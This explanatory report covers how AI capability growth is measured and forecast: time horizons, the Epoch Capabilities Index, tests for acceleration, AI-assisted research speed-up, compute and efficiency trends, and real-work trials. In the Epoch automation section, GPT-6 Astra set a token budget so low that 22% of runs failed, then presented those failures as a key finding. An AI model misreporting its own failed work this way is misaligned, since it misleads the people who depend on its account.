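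For someone preparing safeguards, an error in the doubling time usually matters more than an error in the estimate of today's horizon. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous when horizons are 16 times as long as today's, or four doublings away. A doubling time of 3.6 months leaves about 14 months to prepare, while one of seven months leaves 28. If today's horizon is twice as long as METR estimates, three doublings remain, which shortens the warning by 3.6 months at the faster rate or seven at the slower.

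## Combining benchmarks and testing whether a trend has changed

METR had to keep adding longer tasks because the best models were solving most of the old ones. Models reach near-perfect scores on ordinary benchmarks even faster, so hardly any test gives useful scores for both a 2023 model and a 2026 one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Much of the public evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from this index or from Anthropic's private version of it.

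### How the index links one test to another

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the research. Item response theory normally gives every question its own difficulty. Results for individual questions are often unavailable, so Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as if it were a single question:

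score of a model on a benchmark = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic curve from the section on ceilings, with a slope added for each benchmark. The slope describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. If its tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. A computer adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

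This works only if some models have taken more than one of the tests. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old test and a new model scores 73% on a new test. Neither has taken the other's test, so these scores alone cannot show how far apart the models are. A third model has taken both, scoring 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one. If both slopes are 1, this model is two units above the old test's difficulty and one unit below the new test's, so the new test is three units harder. The new model is one unit above the new test's difficulty, which puts it four units above the old model.

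The answer depends heavily on the model in the middle. If that model should have scored 50% on the new test but a bad scaffold lowered its score, the new test is only two units harder, and the new model drops from four units to three without being retested. The answer depends just as much on the slope. If the new test has a slope of 2, the distances measured on it halve, and the new model again ends up at three.

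Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks.

### Arbitrary units and shifting scores

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every ability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. In the original paper, GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model with a score of 150 therefore isn't "50% better" than one with a score of 100, just as a day at 15°C isn't 50% hotter than one at 10°C.

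Because the computer fits everything together, new results can also move the scores of old models. The table below converts some of the paper's abilities to the current scale and compares them with Epoch AI's data from September 2026:

| Model | 2025 paper, converted | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

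Claude Opus 4 has moved from just below o1 to just above it. Changes in Epoch's method or in the model settings may explain part of this. The shifts are small compared with several years of progress, but two points is nearly two months of progress at the recent pace, so a two-point gap between two models is little evidence that one is more capable.

A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified than expected from their overall ability, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Adding more programming tests would therefore raise Claude's overall score. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

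Despite these problems, the index predicts METR's time horizons better than a typical single benchmark does. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Chance alone can make a trend in past scores appear to bend upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for a real change on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

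Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which represents constant progress. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five curved upwards at different rates. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

Flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, even when the trend has not changed. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to only the early data, measured how well it predicted later models, and repeated this after adding each new data point. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, one of which corrects for frequent releases, which can look like fast progress. Finally, it checked whether dropping individual results changed which curve predicted best.

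On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, so the results are better evidence that progress sped up than of any particular rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

The winning curve had an advantage, though, because Epoch already knew when it chose the eight curves that reasoning models had arrived and done well. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them.

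Epoch AI repeated the comparison for the ECI with data up to 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models started about five points above the other line in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

The progress behind the 6-point average was uneven. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024, so the frontier barely moved for almost a year. Twelve months later, GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, scored 11 points higher. This suggests part of the speed-up began before reasoning models and had other causes. But the flat first year could be an error, since GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1.

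A separate test in the original ECI paper also gave an early date. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with a single bend, and the best fit put the bend in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Progress after the bend was 1.95 times as fast as before. But when they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. If an analyst initially thinks a speed-up is as likely as not, and the procedure always detects a real one, a detection should raise the analyst's estimate from 50% to only 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the procedure to flag possible changes for further study.

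The data in Epoch AI's report cannot show what caused the speed-up, because several things changed at about the same time in 2024. Models began to write out their reasoning, and developers used more reinforcement learning and gave models more computing power for answering questions. The three measures on which progress sped up also consist mostly of mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

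### Could the scale itself have changed?

Lewis argues that the index, like single benchmarks, ranks models roughly correctly but cannot measure the distances between them. Benchmarks have different slopes, so the same gain in ability affects results more on some than on others. One unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and by about 7.4 on one with a slope of 2.

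The shape of the curve is also an assumption. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 versus 0.864), but gives different distances between models. Lewis considers this a minor problem because the choice of curve would hardly change the long-term trend.

A more serious problem is that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks. The ratio rises to about 2 without regularisation, which pulls the fitted slopes towards zero. Many of the new tests also involve mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning. The index may therefore have started to give more weight to reasoning just as reasoning models appeared, which would make steady progress look like a speed-up.

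Lewis suspects the same distortion in METR's time horizons. About a quarter of METR's tasks are single steps that take people seconds or minutes, and most of the rest need many steps. The share of tasks that models solved began to rise faster around when they had finished the short ones. A small gain in reliability on each step can greatly improve success on a long task (see the section on ceilings). If both measures speed up because the tests change partway along the scale, their agreement is not independent evidence.

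This would also explain why WeirdML showed no speed-up, because it is a single benchmark and doesn't switch to a different kind of test partway. The mathematics index falls in between. Its one older benchmark has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the newer ones, and Lewis thinks the index's trend may bend less sharply than the ECI's.

### How well the objection holds up

The formula corrects for steeper slopes, so they do not create a false speed-up by themselves. In the three-model example, doubling the new test's slope halved the distances measured on it. A false speed-up can appear only if the estimated slopes are wrong or the new tests measure a different ability.

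Errors in the slopes probably cannot explain the whole speed-up. Suppose newer tests are twice as steep as older ones, but the index treats them as only 1.5 times as steep. Recent gains would then look about a third too large. Correcting for this would reduce the measured speed-up, from 6 to 14 points a year, from a factor of 2.3 to about 1.75. This check is rough because the computer estimates slopes and abilities together.

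A change in what the tests measure is harder to rule out. Epoch AI's method of predicting later results cannot detect it, because a scale that keeps giving extra weight to reasoning would make future scores just as predictable as a real speed-up would. The WeirdML result does not settle the question either, because it is consistent with both explanations. Epoch AI points out that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

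METR's results offer a little more evidence. Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability from METR's tasks without assuming that longer tasks are harder, and their estimates still matched the published horizons almost perfectly. Errors in human completion times are therefore unlikely to have caused the bend. But Nguyen and Fithian used the same mixture of short and long tasks as METR, so the objection about changing tests still applies.

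Lewis calls this case "far from conclusive". Older tests might have shallow slopes simply because most of the models in the data score near the ceiling on them. The 2024 dividing line was also arbitrary. A speed-up in mathematics and programming is still likely, but its size is uncertain, and the index provides little evidence about whether it extends to other work.

The best way to settle the dispute would be to give every leading model since 2023 the same set of tests. The set would need some tasks that GPT-4 can solve, some that the newest models fail, and many outside mathematics and programming. If the speed-up still appeared, new tests could not be the cause. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis is a shortage of benchmarks covering such a wide range.

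An easier check would be to recalculate the index using only older benchmarks and then only newer ones, and to recalculate METR's trend without the short tasks. Lewis did not refit the index this way because removing data adds noise that could hide a real change, so the check would be informative mainly if the bend still appeared.

### Mythos Preview and the models that followed

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, AECI, from public and internal benchmarks. AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's. On AECI, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview scored about 161 when Anthropic announced it on 7 April. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

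Anthropic estimated the speed-up by fitting one line before a chosen model and another after it. The result depended greatly on which model it chose:

| Break placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

Both rows describe the same models and scores. A later break spreads the jump over less time, which makes the new rate look faster and magnifies any error in the scores. If Mythos Preview's score were three points too high, the yearly rate would be about 8 points too high with the earlier break and 18 points too high with the later one. An error of three points is plausible, since the 90% intervals for leading models on Epoch's index extend about that far in each direction.

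Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after the Mythos announcement. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line that Anthropic had fitted to its models up to Opus 4.6, whereas Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7's lower score was no evidence that Mythos Preview's gain would disappear, because Mythos Preview reportedly belongs to a larger class of models than the Opus series. Nine days also left little time for Mythos Preview to speed up work on Opus 4.7.

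Epoch's index shows what happened to later public models, though its September data have no score for Mythos Preview:

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 155.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 157.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 |

The Opus series gained less than three points between February and May, then nearly four in the next two months. Opus 5 came within a point of Fable 5, the highest-scoring model on the index at the time.

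Fable 5 still held the record on 1 September, but its score was 2.7 points below the trend line for reasoning models, which had reached 165.2. An observer might have concluded that progress was slowing. Ten weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. Epoch AI's line, fitted to the earlier data, projected about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the interval.

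On 17 November Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The November jump is better evidence of a lasting gain than the Mythos jump in April, because two developers reached the same level within days of each other on an index that neither calculates.

It is too early to tell a faster trend from another one-off jump. If the rate had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, models would gain an extra 3.5 points in three months, which is about the margin of error for one model. After six months the difference would be 7 points and much easier to detect, especially if it appeared in several developers' models.

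### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

Public scores leave out models that developers use internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes some of them. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

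METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog post about the assessment, gives the main figures:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
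| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range that would not surprise METR | about 1.3 to 3 times |

The statistical interval covers only part of the uncertainty. A 1.1-times speed-up is very small, so the finding depends on METR's judgement about which analysis is best.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only public models could reasonably conclude that capability jumped once at Mythos and then improved at the old rate. The scores of newer internal models do not fit that account, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

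Epoch's index allows a rough check that does not use Anthropic's private tests. The table below compares the highest-scoring models at the start and end of each period:

| Period | Anthropic's models | All developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to October 2025 | 12.9 points a year | 14.8 points a year |
| October 2025 to November 2026 | 24.4 points a year | 21.8 points a year |
| Speed-up | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |

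These figures are close to METR's 1.9 and 1.4. They are less precise than they look, because each rate depends on only two models and the score for Fable 5.2 comes from a later version of the index. If the second period ends with Fable 5 in June, the speed-ups fall to 1.7 and 1.2. Anthropic's speed-up therefore does not depend on its November model, but most of the evidence for an industry-wide speed-up does.

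METR offers two possible reasons for the gap between its estimates. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. The scores on Epoch's index suggest a third reason. In October 2025 Anthropic's best public model was 3.4 points behind OpenAI's, and by November 2026 Anthropic had set the record. To move from behind to ahead, Anthropic had to improve faster than the frontier, so some of its speed-up was catching up and may not continue.

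### The role of AI and the redacted evidence

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work for the overall pace of progress to double. Progress depends on both computing power and better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra did not take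 part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The two figures are close, but this only weakly supports METR's conclusion, because Cotra's result depends on the assumed balance between labour and computing power, and people may be poor judges of how much faster they work with AI.

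Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that its findings depended on redacted material, but outsiders cannot check how it weighed that material. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

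## Computing power and efficiency as advance signals

Benchmark scores and the indices built from them are available only after a model is finished. Computing power, or compute, can give earlier notice, because a company has to buy chips, build or rent a data centre and find electricity to run it before it can train a larger model. Outsiders can follow much of this through sales figures, company accounts and satellite images.

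Since 2024, the AI chips sold each quarter have had about 2.5 times the total computing power of those sold a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Such spending can be fairly predictable. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, in line with an earlier projection, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

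Predicting what the chips will produce is much harder, because a forecaster has to estimate the training run from the hardware, the model's prediction error from the training run, benchmark scores from that error, and finally useful work from those scores.

### From chips to a training run

Three quantities matter here:

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, it is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^25 operations.
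- Inference compute is the number of operations a trained model uses to answer. A reasoning model that writes ten times as much before answering uses roughly ten times as much.
- Algorithmic efficiency is the ability a developer gets from each operation. If a new method reaches an old model's score with a sixth of the training compute, efficiency has risen sixfold.

Chip sales do not show how a company divides its chips between training, experiments and serving customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers spend a lot of compute on finding better training methods before committing to a long run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this split, which would help outsiders with the first step of the forecast.

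### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining loss is the average of −log(probability of the token that actually came next), so a model that typically gives the right token a 40% chance has a loss of about 0.92. Scaling laws describe how loss falls as training compute rises:

loss = floor + k / compute^a

The floor exists because nobody can predict text perfectly. With an exponent of 0.15, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the loss above the floor. This relationship is the most reliable part of the forecast because a developer can fit the curve to small models before paying for a large one, but it is still only a pattern in past results. In a 2024 interview quoted by Willison (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was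 not certain.

A scaling law also assumes that the training method stays the same. *Scaling Laws*, an online guide, describes how research in 2020 led developers to build much larger models without using much more text. GPT-3 and several successors had 175 to 530 billion parameters, but each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) then trained more than 400 models and found that developers should have used far more text for models of that size. A forecast based on compute alone would have missed the improvement that followed.

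### From loss to benchmark scores

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) extrapolated benchmark scores to models with ten times as much training compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, but 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. An 18-point error can mean predicting that a model will usually fail a task when it usually succeeds.

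*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared about 100 public models without training any. Model families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so the researchers estimated each model's general ability from standard benchmarks and used those estimates to predict results on harder tests, including GPT-4's performance as an agent. This method predicts better across developers than compute alone, but it gives less advance notice because someone has to test the model first.

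Ho and colleagues add that forecasts are hardest before scores have started to rise steeply. That is also when a warning about a dangerous capability would be most useful.

New data from OpenAI allow a more recent test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist published its pretraining losses and argued for using loss to compare developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

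Suppose a forecaster had used GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of them a reasoning model, to convert loss into points on Epoch's index. Between them, the loss fell from about 0.904 to 0.876 and the score rose by about 9 points. At that rate, the forecaster would have predicted a rise of nearly 40 points from the fall in loss between February and mid-November 2026. OpenAI's best score rose by about 18, from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra, so the forecast would have had the right direction but about twice the actual size. This is a rough test because the conversion rate rests on only two models. However, reinforcement learning was also raising scores in 2026, so the fall in loss accounted for less than the full 18 points and the overestimate was even larger.

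The seven-fold figure may not describe a lasting change either. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the fall was catching up, and further falls should be slower. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small.

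Even an accurate forecast of loss would not show which abilities to prepare for. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

### The gains that pretraining missed

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over the same period, the score on Epoch's index rose 27 points. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer. The index's trend also became steeper when these methods came into use. Someone tracking only pretraining would have reported almost no progress.

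Kaplan makes the same point with Anthropic's version of the index, AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

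These results matter for Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that such a limit would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

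Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each splits text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, the one that splits it into 110 tokens has a loss of 0.91 per token and the one that splits it into 140 has 0.71. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. A developer could also worsen its model's loss on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support a limit on loss as one part of a wider agreement, with technical auditors to look for such tricks.

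Published losses can still alert outsiders to a gain in capability before they can test the model. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2.

### Smaller training runs than outsiders assumed

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high. backslashN cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The figure applies to most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

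An earlier hint came in March 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted a writer whom Anthropic had told that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Even so, Vladimir_Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public information, estimated the Claude Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov now considers a figure about a quarter as large.

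A fourfold error is about as large as a year's growth in Anthropic's compute spending, so an outsider who made one would have the right trend but place the model about a year too far along it. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but says algorithmic progress has contributed more to the recent growth in capabilities.

### How fast efficiency is improving

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In an earlier analysis, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-modelling performance halved about every eight months. That is an efficiency gain of nearly threefold a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.8 to 5.3.

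Multiplying training compute by efficiency gives effective compute, the amount that would have produced the same result with the old methods. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold. On a log scale, hardware accounts for log 4 / log 24, or 44% of the growth, so someone who tracks only hardware sees less than half of it. The table keeps compute growth at fourfold and varies the efficiency estimate:

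| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Hardware's share on a log scale | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 100% | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 56% | 22 months |
| 6-fold | 24-fold | 44% | 17 months |
| 12-fold | 48-fold | 36% | 14 months |

Ignoring efficiency makes the warning time look more than twice as long as it is. The difference between the threefold and sixfold estimates changes the warning time much less, by about five months.

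Errors in outside estimates of compute also affect the efficiency figure. If an analyst overestimates every model's compute by the same factor, the growth rate doesn't change. But if the analyst is right about last year's model and overestimates this year's compute by a factor of four, a true 24-fold efficiency gain looks like a sixfold one.

The two factors are not fully independent either, because many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a design might save only a tenth of the compute at 10^20 operations but three-quarters at 10^25. A developer whose compute had not grown would then miss part of the sixfold gain, so the 44% in the example understates the importance of hardware.

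### Legal thresholds

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in California's SB 53. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25.

Efficiency gains weaken any fixed compute threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year, and fewer than 10^25 after about 15 months. More models will cross the threshold as budgets grow, but the models that stay below it will also become more capable.

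International agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters have the same problem. backslashN argues that small, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they are not already. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that matching it with the newest methods would still take about 10^26. If Davidson is right about small training runs, hidden projects would also get less from new methods than the leading developers do.

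A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which models need testing, because regulators can apply it before training starts. It works poorly as the only test of whether a model is dangerous. Lowering the threshold as efficiency improves would keep it tied to roughly the same capability, but would cover more small developers each year. Regulators could add a second condition based on measured ability, though they could apply it only once the model exists.

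### Falling cost as a check on durability

Efficiency gains also make existing abilities cheaper. When a record score depends on an unusually large budget, most users may not be able to afford the ability behind it. If models can then repeat the score for a small fraction of the price, it no longer depends on such a budget.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 reached 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. In mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents, which *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) calculates as a roughly 725-fold drop in under 18 months. The average rate would have produced only a 40-fold drop in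 that time, so this case is not typical.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Competition causes part of any fall in price, and *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that this part stops once prices approach costs. The post therefore tracks the lowest price of open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so no company can charge much more than its costs.

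When a newer model repeats an older model's score at lower cost, contamination is still possible because the newer model may have seen the questions. Luna's result is more convincing because Luna also scores 9 points above o3 on Epoch's index, which combines many tests. However, Luna may have used more reasoning there than in the low-cost GPQA run.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. For example, Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July, and the first closed model to pass that level, GPT-5.4 Pro, came out in March. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which would take about seven months to close at the index's trend of 14 points a year, so "four to seven months" is a fairer summary of the lag than "four months".

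The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in a test of furniture assembly from photographs. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity. These lags matter for safety because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

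A cheaper model's matching score is weaker evidence of a lasting gain if that model was trained on the stronger one's outputs, a method called distillation. Suppose a strong model has memorised a tenth of a test's answers. A cheaper model trained on the strong model's written solutions can learn those answers even if its developer never saw the test. Both scores then depend on the same leaked answers, although they look like independent results from two developers.

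Distillation can also copy the stronger model's performance on common questions without its ability to handle unusual ones. The distilled model would then match the stronger one on a standard benchmark but fall behind on harder or less familiar work. An evaluator can check for this by giving both models new questions and much harder tasks. If the distilled model's score drops much further than the stronger model's, it has caught up on the benchmark but not in the wider ability.

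Skills gained through distillation are still real. A cheap model that learned to find software flaws by imitating a stronger one is just as useful to an attacker as a model that learned the same skill another way. But it could not have learned by imitation until the stronger model existed, so the lag between the two models measures how fast an ability spreads once someone has it. A developer without access to the stronger model's outputs could take much longer to reach the same ability.

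## Tests on real work and figures on adoption

A model can keep its score on fresh questions and still be of little use to an employer, because those questions are self-contained and easy to mark. Work that people are already paid to do is a stricter test of whether a gain is lasting, so some evaluators give models real assignments. Surveys, revenue and usage records give less direct evidence, but from far more people.

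### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand his own work to AI agents. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* explains the idea, which is to pick tasks that people do regularly, see how well AI does them, and check again as models improve. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected them to succeed by the end of the decade.

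Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a larger version in October. They gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt with no human help. The researchers marked the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague.

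Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it. Models did best at coding and data analysis and worst on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

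In November, Hong gave some of Epoch's own work to six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard for employees, although the top score on Epoch's capabilities index had risen from 169 to 174 since the October trial, about four months of progress at the earlier rate.

The five points could still be a lasting gain. A pass mark hides improvement below it, as all-or-nothing scoring does on a benchmark. Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If the task had stayed in with a score near 100%, and every task counted equally, the leaders' average would have been about 68%. The average over the remaining tasks can therefore stay flat while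 more work is automated.

Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and the test measured whether AI could replace employees rather than assist them, even though employees usually get comments on a first draft. Still, Owen (2026) also answered no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, using a separate test of AI research.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is more favourable and calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning one as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. The assessments differ partly because Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make, which let it choose a task it does well, while Epoch asked for particular pieces of work. Mollick also points out that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

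### Freelance projects and professional tasks

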